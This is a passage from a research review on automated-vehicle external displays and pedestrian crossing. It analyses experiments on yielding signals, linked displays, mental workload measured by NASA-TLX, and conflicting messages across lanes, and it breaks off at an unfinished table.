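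Combining the answers of bold and timid people also tends to make d′ too low, so it is better to calculate d′ separately for each person. Each person then needs many trials with each kind of vehicle.

Even so, the method needs far less data than counting collisions. Suppose an experiment has 100 yielding and 100 non-yielding vehicles in each condition, all independent. The difference in d′ between the first two rows of the table, 1.14, would then have a standard error of about 0.33. The rise in c under hesitation, 0.45, would have a standard error of 0.17. Both effects would probably be clearly detectable.

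### More confidence, but only where the vehicle stops

In 2019, researchers in Delft and Munich published a virtual-reality experiment that examined responses to yielding and non-yielding vehicles separately. Its 28 participants, aged 25 on average and mostly German, stood beside a two-lane city street without a marked crossing and held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. About 340 vehicles passed each participant in half an hour, at 50 km/h unless they were slowing down. The analysis covered 45 yielding and 45 non-yielding vehicles per person, and the rest were background traffic.

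Each vehicle had either no display or one of four: front brake lights, a sweeping light bar, a smile or the word "WALK". Yielding vehicles began to brake at 35 m and stopped 7.5 m from the pedestrian. Their displays changed to the yielding message at 50, 35 or 20 m, which was before, at or after the start of braking.

| Display | Time felt safe, yielding vehicles | Time felt safe, non-yielding vehicles |
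|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 18.9% |
| Front brake lights | 74.0% | 18.5% |
| Sweeping light bar | 74.4% | 16.7% |
| Smile | 74.8% | 16.8% |
| "WALK" | 76.2% | 20.1% |

All four displays made people feel safe for longer in front of yielding vehicles (p < 0.001 for each). In front of non-yielding vehicles, the differences were small and not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

The averages for yielding vehicles understate the effect because they include several seconds when the vehicle was stationary. When a yielding vehicle was 20 m away, between one and five of the 28 participants were pressing the button if the vehicle had no display or its display had not yet changed. If the display had changed at 50 or 35 m, between 11 and 20 were pressing the button.

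The results suggest that, of the four outcomes, safe crossings would increase with the displays and dangerous ones would show no clear change. Participants recognised yielding vehicles sooner, which is the opposite of hesitation, but they were no warier of vehicles that didn't yield, so they didn't show informed caution either. The benefit is a shorter wait, and the experiment gives no evidence that fewer people would step in front of a vehicle that keeps going.

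This could be because the displays never changed on non-yielding vehicles, so, as the researchers point out, participants learned no more from them than from a vehicle without a display. The varied timing made an unchanged display even less informative, because it could still switch to "yielding" until the vehicle was 20 m away, or 1.4 s at full speed. The researchers suggested testing a display that changes from neutral to an explicit "not yielding" signal. The Minho team later tested such a signal, and it discouraged crossing in the headset but not in the CAVE.

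The table can't be used to calculate d′ and c because it gives shares of time rather than crossing rates. But participants also looked at screenshots of each display afterwards and said whether they would feel safe to cross. Those answers give usable rates if "not sure" counts as staying on the kerb.

| Display | Felt safe, yielding message | Felt safe, non-yielding message | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
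| Front brake lights | 18 of 28 | 7 of 28 | 1.04 | 0.15 |
| Sweeping light bar | 17 of 28 | 4 of 28 | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| Smile | 22 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 2.59 | 0.51 |
| "WALK" | 27 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 3.61 | 0.00 |

These values are rough, since one different answer could change the d′ for "WALK" by more than 0.3, but the differences between the displays are large. The brake lights did badly partly because of their colour. They were green while the vehicle kept its speed and turned light cyan when it yielded, and a quarter of participants said they would feel safe in front of the green lamp.

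That misunderstanding of the brake lights might have been dangerous on a road, but it didn't appear in the main experiment. When moving vehicles didn't yield, people felt safe for about as long with the brake lights as with no display. They probably used the vehicle's movement to correct their misreading. A test with still pictures can therefore exaggerate both the harm of an unclear message and the benefit of a clear one.

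Participants differed a great deal in boldness. Those who felt safe for longer in front of yielding vehicles without a display also tended to feel safe for longer in front of non-yielding ones (r = 0.66), as they would if each person had their own threshold. The displays barely changed which participants were bolder. Because of these differences, researchers who compare one group that sees a display with another that doesn't could easily mistake a difference between people for an effect of the display.

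The traffic was somewhat predictable because a yielding vehicle always came after a non-yielding one, and one participant admitted to expecting some vehicles to stop even though they hadn't noticed the signs. However, without a display, the length of time people felt safe didn't increase as the experiment went on, so predictability is unlikely to explain the results.

### Braking for someone else

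Madigan, Mun Lee and Lyu (2023) tested both yielding and non-yielding vehicles in a CAVE experiment, reported in *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles*, and found that the vehicle's behaviour mattered most. A second 2019 experiment from Delft let participants walk instead of pressing a button. They walked forward faster in front of yielding vehicles if there was a display, and held back in front of non-yielding ones.

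A display can also reduce hesitation that the vehicle itself causes. Tian, Luo and Tan (2025), in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, showed 23 participants three styles of braking, with and without a text display. Harsh braking made people reluctant to cross, and the text offset this. The experiment concerned the seconds in which a vehicle slows to yield, so it provides evidence about H but not about F. Informed caution and over-reliance would both produce the same increase in willingness to cross.

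The distinction is hardest to make when a vehicle may be braking for something other than the pedestrian. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2024 with an AV that slowed down either for the pedestrian or for traffic ahead. It signalled with familiar flashing headlights or an unfamiliar, slowly pulsing light band. The headlights made people cross more often whether or not the vehicle was slowing for them, and led to more collisions than the light band. H and F rose together, as in the over-reliance row of the invented example. If every braking vehicle had yielded, the researchers would have seen only the rise in H and counted it as a benefit.

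### A red crosswalk in front of a stopped car

On a two-lane road, crossing can be unsafe even when one vehicle is yielding. Researchers in Sydney examined this situation in 2024 in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their 32 participants wore headsets and walked across a virtual two-way street with no marked crossing and a mix of AVs and human-driven vehicles. In every trial an AV in the near lane stopped for the pedestrian, so the danger came from the far lane.

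Each participant crossed under three conditions. In the first, the vehicles had no display. In the second, each AV had its own display. A cyan light band began to sweep inwards when the AV braked. Once it had stopped, the AV projected a green crosswalk on the road, whatever was happening in the other lane.

In the third condition, the AVs shared information. The AV in the near lane projected a red crosswalk while the far lane was unsafe and turned it green when both lanes were safe. A Wi-Fi symbol showed that the vehicles were connected. The researchers intended the red crosswalk to mean that people could proceed with more care, not that they had to stay on the kerb.

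The far lane also had three scenarios: an AV yielded, a human driver yielded, or nobody yielded. When nobody yielded, the linked display stayed red throughout, even though some gaps in traffic were long enough to cross. The researchers included this scenario to see how people weigh an overcautious signal against their own judgement. A system with a poor connection might well behave this way.

Gaps between vehicles ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 s, and participants spent about 4 s in the far lane. The shortest gaps were too short for an average walker, while the longest left more than 2 s to spare. A careful pedestrian would have treated the red crosswalk as a reason to look and then crossed in one of the long gaps, with no need to wait for green.

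### What people did at the red crosswalk

Without a display, participants set off an average of 12.8 s after the near AV began to brake, compared with 10.5 s with separate displays and 12.2 s with linked ones. Only the difference between no display and separate displays was statistically significant (p = 0.048). The AV would have stopped within about 7 s, so participants spent most of the wait in front of a stationary vehicle, presumably watching the far lane.

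These averages combine all three scenarios, so they can't show how long people waited at the permanently red crosswalk. Participants stepped into the road in all but three of the 288 trials, and those three were all in the scenario where nobody yielded. The red crosswalk therefore kept at most three of the 32 participants from stepping out, though it may have delayed others.

It didn't measurably protect them either. All 29 collisions happened in the far lane. Each scenario in the table had 32 trials per condition.

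| Far lane | Collisions, no display | Collisions, separate displays | Collisions, linked displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AV yields | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A human driver yields | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Nobody yields | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| All scenarios | 7 | 10 | 12 |

When no vehicle yielded, six participants had a collision when the crosswalk was permanently red and five when it was green. If the warning had produced informed caution, fewer participants should have had a collision when it was red. A moderate benefit could have gone undetected in 32 trials, but there was no sign of one.

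The biggest differences were in the scenario with a yielding human driver. The difference between zero and five collisions falls just short of statistical significance, and the largest of several differences is sometimes due to chance. Across all scenarios, the researchers found no significant relation between display type and collisions (p = 0.38). As in the Minho experiments, the virtual vehicles did not brake in an emergency.

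Participants blamed 13 collisions on misjudging distance or time, partly because of the limits of virtual reality, and ten on assuming that the vehicles would stop or slow down. Three collisions, all with separate displays, came from misreading the display. Those participants thought that the green crosswalk applied to the whole street when it covered only one lane. One of them had learned about linked displays beforehand and assumed that these vehicles were connected too.

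Separate displays thus led people to start crossing about two seconds earlier, and led a few of them to enter the far lane without checking it. This resembles over-reliance, but there were too few collisions to establish it. The linked displays prevented this misunderstanding. It is less clear that they made people more careful, because people started no later than without a display and had no fewer collisions. The article's abstract reports that the linked displays encouraged cautious crossings, but the support comes mainly from interviews, in which many participants described the red crosswalk as a reason for caution.

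Even the interviews contain several kinds of caution. Some participants looked around more carefully. Others saw red and refused to consider crossing. One crossed anyway because the projection looked like a zebra crossing. Several were irritated by a red signal on an apparently clear road, and people who knew how the design worked were confused as well. Red suggests "stop" and a crosswalk suggests "go", so the hesitation may have had more to do with the mixed message than with the idea of linking the vehicles. (The published tallies of these comments need care, since one of them counts 22 people in a group of 16.)

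### Workload, trust and feeling safe

The workload results do not suggest that displays overload pedestrians. Average scores on the NASA-TLX, which ran from 0 to 100, were 40 without a display, 33 with separate displays and 38 with linked ones, though the differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Scores varied most between participants for linked displays. This fits the interviews, in which some participants found the extra information helpful and others couldn't work out what the Wi-Fi symbol meant.

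Participants felt safer with either kind of display than without one, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale. But they had the fewest collisions and waited longest when there was no display. Their higher ratings are therefore not evidence that displays made them safer. Feeling safer might even reduce safety if it makes people less attentive, although the collision figures are too uncertain to show this.

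General trust in the automation rose significantly only with separate displays, by 0.5 points over the condition without displays (p = 0.036). Some participants trusted the green crosswalk because it was simple and never changed, but some of them also misread it before a collision. Trust in the linked displays fell when a vehicle in the far lane failed to stop. A few participants reasoned that if the cars really were connected, when one yielded the others should have yielded too.

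*Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-automated Driving Car Interaction* (Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe, 2021) proposed that explaining the reasoning behind a display would help pedestrians predict what an AV will do and make better decisions. In Sydney, half the participants received an explanation of linked displays three days before the experiment. They rated the vehicles as slightly less understandable and predictable than the other half did (p = 0.024), but had 13 collisions compared with the other group's 16. The researchers suggest that the uninformed group was overconfident, while the informed group had become aware of how complicated the system was. If so, the lower ratings could reflect a more accurate view, and instruction might need to include practice as well as reading.

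### When the display arrives after the decision

In shared spaces, pedestrians and vehicles use the same street at low speed without clear rules about who goes first, so a display could be useful there. Feng, Farah and van Arem (2023), in *Effect of eHMI on pedestrian road crossing behavior in shared space*, tested this at Delft with a virtual copy of the Marineterrein, a district of Amsterdam. According to the abstract, 53 participants each crossed three times in front of an AV: once without a display, once with a green pedestrian sign on the windscreen and once with a green zebra crossing projected on the road.

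The displays had no significant effect on when people started crossing, how long they took or how fast they walked. The researchers suggest this was because the AV was slow, so its movement mattered more than the message, and because it started far enough away that nobody had to make an urgent decision.

The timing suggests a simpler explanation. The AV set off from 30 m away at 15 km/h, slowed to 10 km/h after 15 m and switched on its display when it was 5.6 m away. At those speeds, the display would come on roughly 7 s after the start. Participants decided to cross after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 s, when the AV was still about 24 m away. Most therefore decided about five seconds before the display came on. Many had not yet looked at the AV when they decided (17 participants without a display, 28 with the pedestrian sign and 18 with the zebra crossing). The experiment provides little evidence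 on whether a display affects the decision to cross, because few participants could have used it to decide.

Feng and colleagues also told participants to cross at the last moment they felt safe. This differs from everyday crossing and makes an early start hard to interpret. Because the AV yielded in every trial, F can't be calculated, and the experiment could show hesitation but not informed caution or over-reliance.

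Participants did look at the AV for less time with either display than without one (p = 0.048 for the sign and p = 0.036 for the zebra crossing). This conflicts with the article's discussion, which describes the displays as directing attention towards the AV. People may have needed less time to confirm that the AV would stop, or may have stopped checking. With a vehicle that always yields, both would look the same and neither would lead to a collision.

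Where people look is also hard to interpret in newer work. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) describes a display that adapts to what the pedestrian seems to intend. In virtual reality, it made crossings more efficient and reduced "gaze distraction", which the article presents as an advantage. Looking less at a display helps if people watch the traffic instead, but not if they stop watching altogether. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See*, argue that most displays report only on their own vehicle and can therefore capture attention or encourage misplaced reliance. Their alternative directs pedestrians' attention to other hazards.

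## Whether reading one display adds mental workload

The worry about mental workload starts from a limit on short-term memory. Eisma and colleagues cite Miller's law, a 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items, give or take two. A pedestrian who reads a display also has to reconcile the message with what the vehicle is doing. This can be hardest when the message is most useful, as when a display announces a stop before the AV brakes and the pedestrian reads "yielding" on a vehicle still travelling at full speed.

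Two tasks interfere with each other more if they use the same mental resources, as Wang, Tran and Tomitsch note in *Physiological Measurements in Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Research*, a review of work up to May 2024. Watching traffic and reading a display both use vision.

The counter-argument is that judging a vehicle's movement also takes effort, and a clear message can replace some of it. Colley, Kopp and colleagues point out in *eHMI for All* (2026) that a vehicle that begins to slow down may be yielding, approaching cautiously or unsure what to do. AVs may be even harder to judge than human drivers. Wilbrink and Oehl write in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (2026) that AVs typically brake later and more smoothly, without the small changes of speed that pedestrians interpret as signals.

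A display therefore adds load overall only if reading it takes more effort than the judgement it replaces. How much it replaces depends on the pedestrian. Someone who reads the message and still checks the vehicle's movement as carefully as before does extra work. Pedestrians who stop checking save effort but won't notice if the message is wrong, so a lower workload score doesn't always mean they are safer.

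### Two questions about load

Researchers often merge two questions. One is whether the display adds mental load, which requires comparing the same crossing with and without it. The other is whether load from elsewhere, such as a phone call, stops people from using the display, which requires comparing busy pedestrians with unoccupied ones while the display is on. The answers can differ, because someone on the phone may miss a message that an unoccupied pedestrian could read with almost no effort.

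To learn whether a display still helps busy pedestrians, researchers need to compare vehicles with and without one, both when pedestrians are busy and when they aren't, in the same experiment. Suppose a phone call slows everyone's response by one second, with or without a display. People would respond to the display more slowly, but it would help them as much as before. An experiment in which every vehicle has a display would show only the slower response.

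### Rating effort with the NASA-TLX

Hart and Staveland developed the NASA-TLX at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used it in 2024. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how poorly they think they performed, their effort and their frustration. In the original version, they also compare the six scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, so the overall score is

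F = Σ Mᵢ·Pᵢ ÷ 15

where Mᵢ is the rating on scale i and Pᵢ is the number of times the person chose that scale. The following ratings are invented.

| Scale | Rating (0–100) | Times chosen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Performance | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Effort | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
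| Total | 210 | 15 | 690 |

This pedestrian's weighted score is 690 ÷ 15 = 46. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings, as in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), an experiment on steering groups of robots. With that method, the same answers give 210 ÷ 6 = 35. The two scores differ by 11 points, which is more than the 7-point difference between no display and separate displays in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2024 experiment in Sydney.

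Researchers also use different scoring ranges, and some ask only about mental demand, so scores from different experiments are rarely comparable. A more serious problem for research on displays is that people fill in the questionnaire afterwards. Their answers cover the whole crossing, including the wait and any fright at the end, so researchers can't isolate the workload of the second or so spent reading the message.

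A low workload score also does not prove that people understood the display. *A Framework for Disentangling Efficiency from Effectiveness* separates whether people grasp a message from how quickly and easily they respond to it, and treats the NASA-TLX and reaction times as measures of the latter. For example, someone who misunderstands an ambiguous "Stop" may still find it very easy to read.

### Eyes, bodies and waiting times

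Ye and colleagues also measure load by the share of time that people look at something. But people may look at a display for a long time because it is confusing or because it is useful. In the experiment by Eisma and colleagues, "Don't walk" required the most eye movements of the six messages, presumably because it is the longest, but people answered it almost as fast as any other. Colley and colleagues found that people who looked at the AV for longer reported slightly lower mental demand, and concluded that looking at it had helped them. But the correlation (ρ = −0.11) accounts for only about 1% of the variation, and relaxed people may simply have taken more time to look.

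An advantage of signals from the body is that researchers can record them during the crossing. The review by Wang, Tran and Tomitsch found nine experiments on pedestrians and AVs that did this. Six tracked people's eyes, two recorded electrical activity in the brain, and one used a wristband to measure heart rate and skin conductance. Only two of the nine used the recordings to estimate mental workload. Seven took place in laboratories, where people move little and the equipment works best.

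These signals also respond to things other than workload. Pupils widen when people think hard. In the experiment by Eisma and colleagues, they averaged 4.02 mm across when participants were remembering five digits and 3.90 mm when they had nothing to remember, which confirmed that the digits were demanding. But when the picture of the car appeared, everyone's pupils shrank sharply because the screen became brighter, which made it difficult to see how much effort the message required. A glowing display on a dark street would cause the same problem.

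A newer method measures how much attention people have left over. In *Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* (2025), 24 people watched videos of vehicle platoons while listening for an occasional odd tone. The brain reacts to such a tone with a wave called the P300, which is usually smaller when another task takes up attention. Some displays showed two levels of crossing risk and others showed three. When only some of the vehicles had displays, the three-level version produced less workload than one of the two-level versions, so more detailed messages are not always more demanding. This comparison was between designs, so it can't show whether any of them was more demanding than no display.

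Waiting time is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues link longer waits to higher mental load, whereas the abstract of *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* describes people's behavior with linked displays as cautious crossing. A pedestrian who is slow to start may be struggling to work out what a message means, or may have understood it and decided to check the other lane.

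Results from Colley and colleagues show that waiting time can be a poor measure of workload. In virtual reality, 40 people took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver, and met AVs with and without a light band. The light band lowered reported mental demand, and this effect did not differ significantly between roles. If waiting time measured workload, waits should have become shorter in all three roles. Drivers entered the junction sooner with the light band (13.8 s compared with 15.1 s), but cyclists entered later (20.2 s compared with 18.8 s), and pedestrians showed no significant change. Pedestrians waited longest when a cyclist was crossing their path (about 18 s compared with 14 s), and may have been letting the cyclist pass.

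### The same crossing with and without a display

That experiment, presented at CHI in April 2026, is also among the more direct tests of whether a display adds mental load. The light band ran around all four sides of the AV and pulsed slowly in cyan to show that the vehicle was yielding. Participants rated mental demand from 1 to 20 after each of 18 scenarios, six of them as pedestrians. The average rating was 10.2 without the display and 7.8 with it (p < 0.001). These averages combine all three roles. The effect didn't differ significantly between roles, so it probably holds for pedestrians too, although a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

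Colley and colleagues also found that pedestrians divided their gaze in much the same way with and without the display, mostly between AVs and human-driven cars. This is evidence against the concern that a display draws attention away from other traffic, at least for a light band on a road where some cars in the far lane did not stop. The evidence is only descriptive, because the researchers did not test the gaze shares statistically.

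The conditions favoured the display. The AV yielded in every scenario, and the instructions told participants that one of the vehicles would stop for them. They only had to find out which one and when, which a light band can show well. On a real street, they would also have to consider that perhaps no vehicle would stop. According to the article, the researchers didn't explain the display because they wanted to test whether it was intuitive, but the introductory text in the appendix told participants that the LED strip would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross. The workload scores therefore don't include the effort of working out what an unfamiliar signal means.

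A further doubt is that the band seems to have started blinking only once the AV had stopped, and some participants complained that it came too late. By then pedestrians could already tell from the AV's movement that it was yielding, so the display can't have spared them much judgement during the approach. It may have reassured them instead, which would explain why they reported less mental demand but didn't cross any sooner. Reassurance would also fit the other ratings, because people felt safer, trusted the AV more and found it more useful when it had a display. Since all these ratings improved together, it is hard to know how much of the drop in reported mental demand reflects less effort and how much reflects general approval.

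Tong's thesis, *Reducing pedestrian mental workload* (University of Nottingham Ningbo China, 2026), compared display designs with very different amounts of detail. The displays used augmented reality, which adds images to a person's view of the street, and had human features to make up for the missing driver. In the final experiment, 28 people in virtual reality met AVs with no display, a detailed human figure, a simplified face, or a design the participant had put together earlier in the project.

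Participants reported less workload with the human-like displays than with no display, and the least with their own designs. After controlling for how soon the vehicle would arrive, Tong found that the odds of accepting a gap were about 1.3 times as high with the simplified face as with no display (coefficient 0.24), and about 2.4 times as high with the personal designs (coefficient 0.86). The detailed figure had no significant effect on gap acceptance.

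Tong concludes that simplified cues reduce workload most effectively and that unsafe crossings did not increase. The advantage of simplicity is plausible, since a detailed figure takes longer to look at and the detail doesn't show whether the vehicle will stop. The result for personal designs is less useful for vehicles, because a light or sign on a vehicle has to work for everyone, while glasses could show each wearer a different design. Participants had also picked out the elements they found most intuitive, so they knew their display before they saw it in traffic, and people tend to judge their own work favorably.

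The Sydney experiment, however, found no significant reduction in workload, and the researchers suggest that two-way traffic or the extra signals may explain why. In Wilbrink and Oehl's study, when two AVs approached at once, a light band lowered workload only if both were yielding. Experiments with a no-display condition have so far given little sign that one simple, familiar display makes crossing more tiring, and some found that it makes crossing less tiring. But they measured how hard crossing felt, and crossing may feel easy even to a pedestrian who has overlooked a car in the far lane.

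### Reading a display while busy with something else

In *External Human-Machine-Interfaces on Automated Vehicles* (2022), Weiß, Eisele and Petzoldt tested whether mental load from another task stops people from understanding a display. The online study had 85 participants aged 18 to 78. Before each picture of an AV, they had to memorize the positions of zero, three or six white dots on a grid. They then saw an icon on the AV's grille and answered as quickly as possible whether they could cross. Afterwards, they picked out the one dot that had moved.

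The extra load made no significant difference to how well people understood the icons. Their average answer time fell from 2.55 s with nothing to remember to 2.44 s with three positions to remember and 2.39 s with six, but none of the pairwise differences was significant.

The icons made far more difference. The clarity score in the table is 0% if people split evenly between "yes" and "no" and 100% if they all give the same answer. A score of 40% means a 70–30 split.

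| Icon | Clarity | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric, can cross | 95% | 1.70 s |
| Egocentric, cannot cross | 93% | 2.01 s |
| Allocentric, yielding | 51% | 2.59 s |
| Allocentric, not yielding | 40% | 3.06 s |

The slowest of these icons took 1.36 s longer than the fastest, while the heaviest memory load changed the average by only 0.16 s. Someone who needs 3 s to answer would use up the whole of a 3 s gap. (The times include pressing a key on a home computer, and people had no movement cues to help them, so they say more about the ranking of the icons than about behaviour at the kerb.)

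The experiment by Weiß and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that cognitive load should not be a central concern in the design of displays. Every picture had an icon, so they could not test whether the icon added load. They asked participants to rate their effort after each trial to check that the memory task was demanding, but the article doesn't give these ratings. Remembering dots also leaves the eyes free, unlike watching a second car. The researchers acknowledge that other distractions, such as a second visual task, might have an effect.

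The icon experiment followed up one by Eisma and colleagues that used text messages. They had expected that holding digits in memory would make people slower and less consistent, but people answered sooner and their answers hardly changed. Eisma and colleagues suggest that participants hurried their answers so that they could type in the digits before forgetting them. This explanation fits the text-message experiment, where the picture disappeared as soon as people answered. It fits the icon experiment less well, because the part of the trial with the icons lasted 8 s however quickly people responded.

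In the 2021 results, 99% of the students who saw "Don't walk" said that they could not cross when they had no digits to remember, compared with 95% when they had five. The drop came from four students who changed their answer from "cannot cross" to "can cross", while nobody changed in the other direction. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.125), but no result based on only four changes could be. If load had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all four going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. Four answers are far too few to show that busy people misread warnings, and some may have been typing errors, but the result still matters because a pedestrian who makes this mistake walks in front of a car.

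The students in the final sample may also have been unusually good at the task. Eisma and colleagues tested 165 students and excluded 62 who answered too early or too late in at least five of the 18 trials. Many of them had misunderstood the instructions, but the rule would also remove people who could not keep up.

Every vehicle in these two experiments had a message, so neither experiment can show whether a display is still better than no display when people are busy. *The effect of cognitive load on the effect of external Human-Machine Interfaces*, a master's thesis at Delft (van Gent, 2022), included that comparison. The 23 participants watched 10-second scenes and pressed the space bar when they thought it was safe to cross. The approaching car showed text, flashing lights or no signal. To raise the load, van Gent limited the picture to a window that followed the participant's gaze,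 which prevented the use of peripheral vision.

With a restricted view, participants made fewer and smaller eye movements and looked at each spot for longer. They responded better to text or lights than to no signal, and van Gent found no proof that the restricted view changed this. According to the thesis, there may have been no effect, or the restricted view may not have raised the load enough. Restricting the view makes the scene harder to see rather than filling memory, so this experiment tested a different kind of load from the two memory experiments.

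Colley and colleagues made the same comparison with people and traffic as the distraction. Pedestrians stood near the participant in some scenarios, and a cyclist crossed the participant's path in others. The display reduced mental demand by a similar amount in all of them. But the distractions were mild. In pairwise comparisons, mental demand did not differ significantly between any of the scenarios, so the result can't show how the display affects someone under real strain.

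*Ranking Crossing Scenario Complexity for eHMIs Testing* (2023) suggests how much heavier the load can be. Ten people at Loughborough University in England walked across virtual roads and rated their workload on a version of the NASA-TLX adapted for simulators. None of the vehicles had a display, so the results can't settle either question about displays, but they do show which streets would be demanding places to test one.

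| Scenario | Average workload |
|---|---|
| Simple crossing, with a bus to catch | 19.6 |
| Dusk and rain | 38.2 |
| Busiest street scene, with 200 to 300 objects | 42.3 |
| Talking on the phone | 42.5 |
| Two-lane road | 48.6 |
| T-junction with a restricted view | 57.9 |

All five harder scenarios scored significantly higher for workload than the simple crossing, though the averages come from only nine people because one filled in the questionnaire incorrectly. A phone conversation more than doubled the workload but didn't significantly delay the start of the crossing, which is another reason not to use waiting time as a substitute for measuring workload. Some participants said they had missed gaps because they were distracted and noticed them too late. At the junction, three people never crossed, and one who did described running without being sure it was safe. The researchers propose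 testing displays in a more complex environment in future.

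## Several vehicles showing messages at once

Each display gives information about one vehicle, but a pedestrian crossing a wide road has to get past all the vehicles. Mental workload should be most likely to cancel the benefit of displays in this situation, because pedestrians have several messages to compare.

### Two lanes that always disagreed

Ye and colleagues published the most detailed test in January 2026. Their 45 participants, aged 20 to 28, crossed a virtual four-lane street without traffic lights while wearing headsets that tracked their eyes. Two streams of AVs passed in the two nearest lanes at 14.4 km/h, with a vehicle every 4 s. The AVs in each lane had no display, an egocentric message ("Walk" or "Stop") or an allocentric message ("Braking" or "Driving"). All messages were text in the same colour, so colour could not affect the results.

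Each of the two lanes had three options, making nine combinations. Participants saw every combination twice, once with only the near lane yielding and once with only the far lane yielding. Each person completed 18 trials, for a total of 810. To limit the number of trials, the researchers left out traffic in which both lanes yielded or neither did.

As a result, the messages conflicted whenever both lanes had displays, for example "Walk" in one lane and "Stop" in the other. Any effect of displays in both lanes could come from the number of messages or from the contradiction between them. The practice trials had traffic in only one lane, so they didn't prepare participants for conflicting messages.

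### Lower workload but smaller margins

The table shows the averages for each combination. PET is the margin left before the next vehicle arrives. The last column is calculated from the statistical model for the NASA-TLX.

| Near-lane display | Far-lane display | Wait before crossing | PET, near lane | Workload compared with no displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.7 s | 2.63 s | – |
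| Allocentric | None | 8.9 s | 1.68 s | −30% |
| Egocentric | None | 7.6 s | 1.82 s | −36% |
| None | Allocentric | 9.5 s | 1.98 s | −24% |
| None | Egocentric | 9.1 s | 2.01 s | −17% |
| Allocentric | Allocentric | 15.0 s | 1.61 s | +14% |
| Allocentric | Egocentric | 14.2 s | 1.21 s | +10% |
| Egocentric | Allocentric | 13.4 s | 1.42 s | +14% |
| Egocentric | Egocentric | 13.6 s | 1.91 s | +16% |

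With displays in one lane, participants found crossing easier and set off 2 to 4 s sooner than with no displays, but their average PET was 0.6 to 1.0 s shorter. With displays in both lanes, they found crossing slightly harder and waited longer than with no displays. Their average PET was even shorter than with displays in one lane, except when the messages in both lanes were egocentric. In that case it was 1.91 s, within the range for displays in one lane.

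PET was lower in all eight combinations with displays, but workload was lower in four of them and higher in the other four. If extra workload were the main danger, displays in one lane should have made people safer than no displays.

The longer waits with displays in both lanes didn't make crossing safer. Vehicles in the non-yielding lane followed one another at a fixed interval, so waiting 15 s instead of 11.7 s meant letting roughly one more vehicle pass before crossing in a gap of the same length. The extra time could help only if participants used it to time their start better, and the smaller margins suggest that they didn't.

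Safety margins were smallest when the two lanes used different kinds of message. Average PET was 1.21 and 1.42 s for the mixed combinations and 1.61 and 1.91 s for the matching ones. If one manufacturer chose "Walk" and another chose "Driving", pedestrians would regularly meet the mixed combinations.

### How the workload figures add up

The model predicts the logarithm of the NASA-TLX score. It has one term for the near-lane display, one for the far-lane display and an interaction term for having both. For allocentric messages in both lanes,

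change in log workload = −0.361 − 0.280 + 0.775 = 0.134

and e^0.134 is 1.14, so workload is about 14% higher than without displays. A score of 40 would rise to about 46.

The interaction term of 0.775 measures how far workload is from what it would be if the reductions from the two displays simply combined. It does not mean that workload more than doubled, as 0.775 would on its own. The combined reductions would lower workload by 47% (e^−0.641 = 0.53), but the interaction cancels all of that and raises workload slightly.

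Ye and colleagues write that all four combinations with displays in both lanes significantly increased workload, but they tested the significance of the interaction terms, not of each combination's total effect. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 27% for the 14% rise. The 10% rise, with an allocentric message in the near lane and an egocentric one in the far lane, could be due to chance. The reductions with displays in only one lane, however, are large and clear.

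The same method works for waiting time, and its result can be checked against the published averages. For allocentric messages in both lanes, the terms are −0.265, −0.240 and +0.771, which sum to 0.266. Multiplying the 11.7 s wait without displays by e^0.266 gives 15.2 s, close to the measured 15.0 s.

### Attention drawn to the wrong lane

The eye-tracking data may partly explain the smaller margins. Of the time participants spent looking at AVs before crossing, 17% went to those in the far lane when no vehicles had displays. When only the far lane had displays, this share rose to 34% with allocentric messages and 27% with egocentric ones. According to the model, these displays also reduced the time people spent looking at near-lane vehicles by 39% and 45% respectively, although those vehicles had not changed and could hit the pedestrian first.

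The far lane also drew more attention when its message differed in kind from the near lane's. It received 33% or 34% of looking time in the mixed combinations and 27% in the matching ones. The mixed combinations also had the smallest margins.

Ye and colleagues treat looking at the far lane before crossing as distraction, which is only partly fair because participants had to cross that lane too. In their analysis, people who gave far-lane vehicles a larger share of their attention had more serious conflicts in the near lane, but people who gave more attention to the far-lane display had fewer serious conflicts in the far lane. Information about the far lane seems useful, but it reaches pedestrians when they still need to watch the near one.

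Text that describes the vehicle (allocentric) also took longer to read than text addressed to the pedestrian (egocentric), such as "Walk". When only the near lane had displays, participants spent 19% of their near-lane looking time on allocentric text and 14% on egocentric text. They rated the egocentric messages as more useful and more satisfying. "Walk" requires no interpretation, so it is easy to follow even when it comes from the wrong vehicle.

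### What "misled" meant

When one lane displayed a yielding message and the other lane was not yielding, Ye and colleagues counted a participant as misled if the participant both looked at the non-yielding vehicles for an unusually short time and waited an unusually short time before crossing in front of them. They based the limits for "unusually short" on trials with the same traffic but no display in the yielding lane.

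The table shows the share of participants who met this definition, out of 45 in each cell.

| Message in the yielding lane | Message in the non-yielding lane | Misled when the near lane yields | Misled when the far lane yields |
|---|---|---|---|
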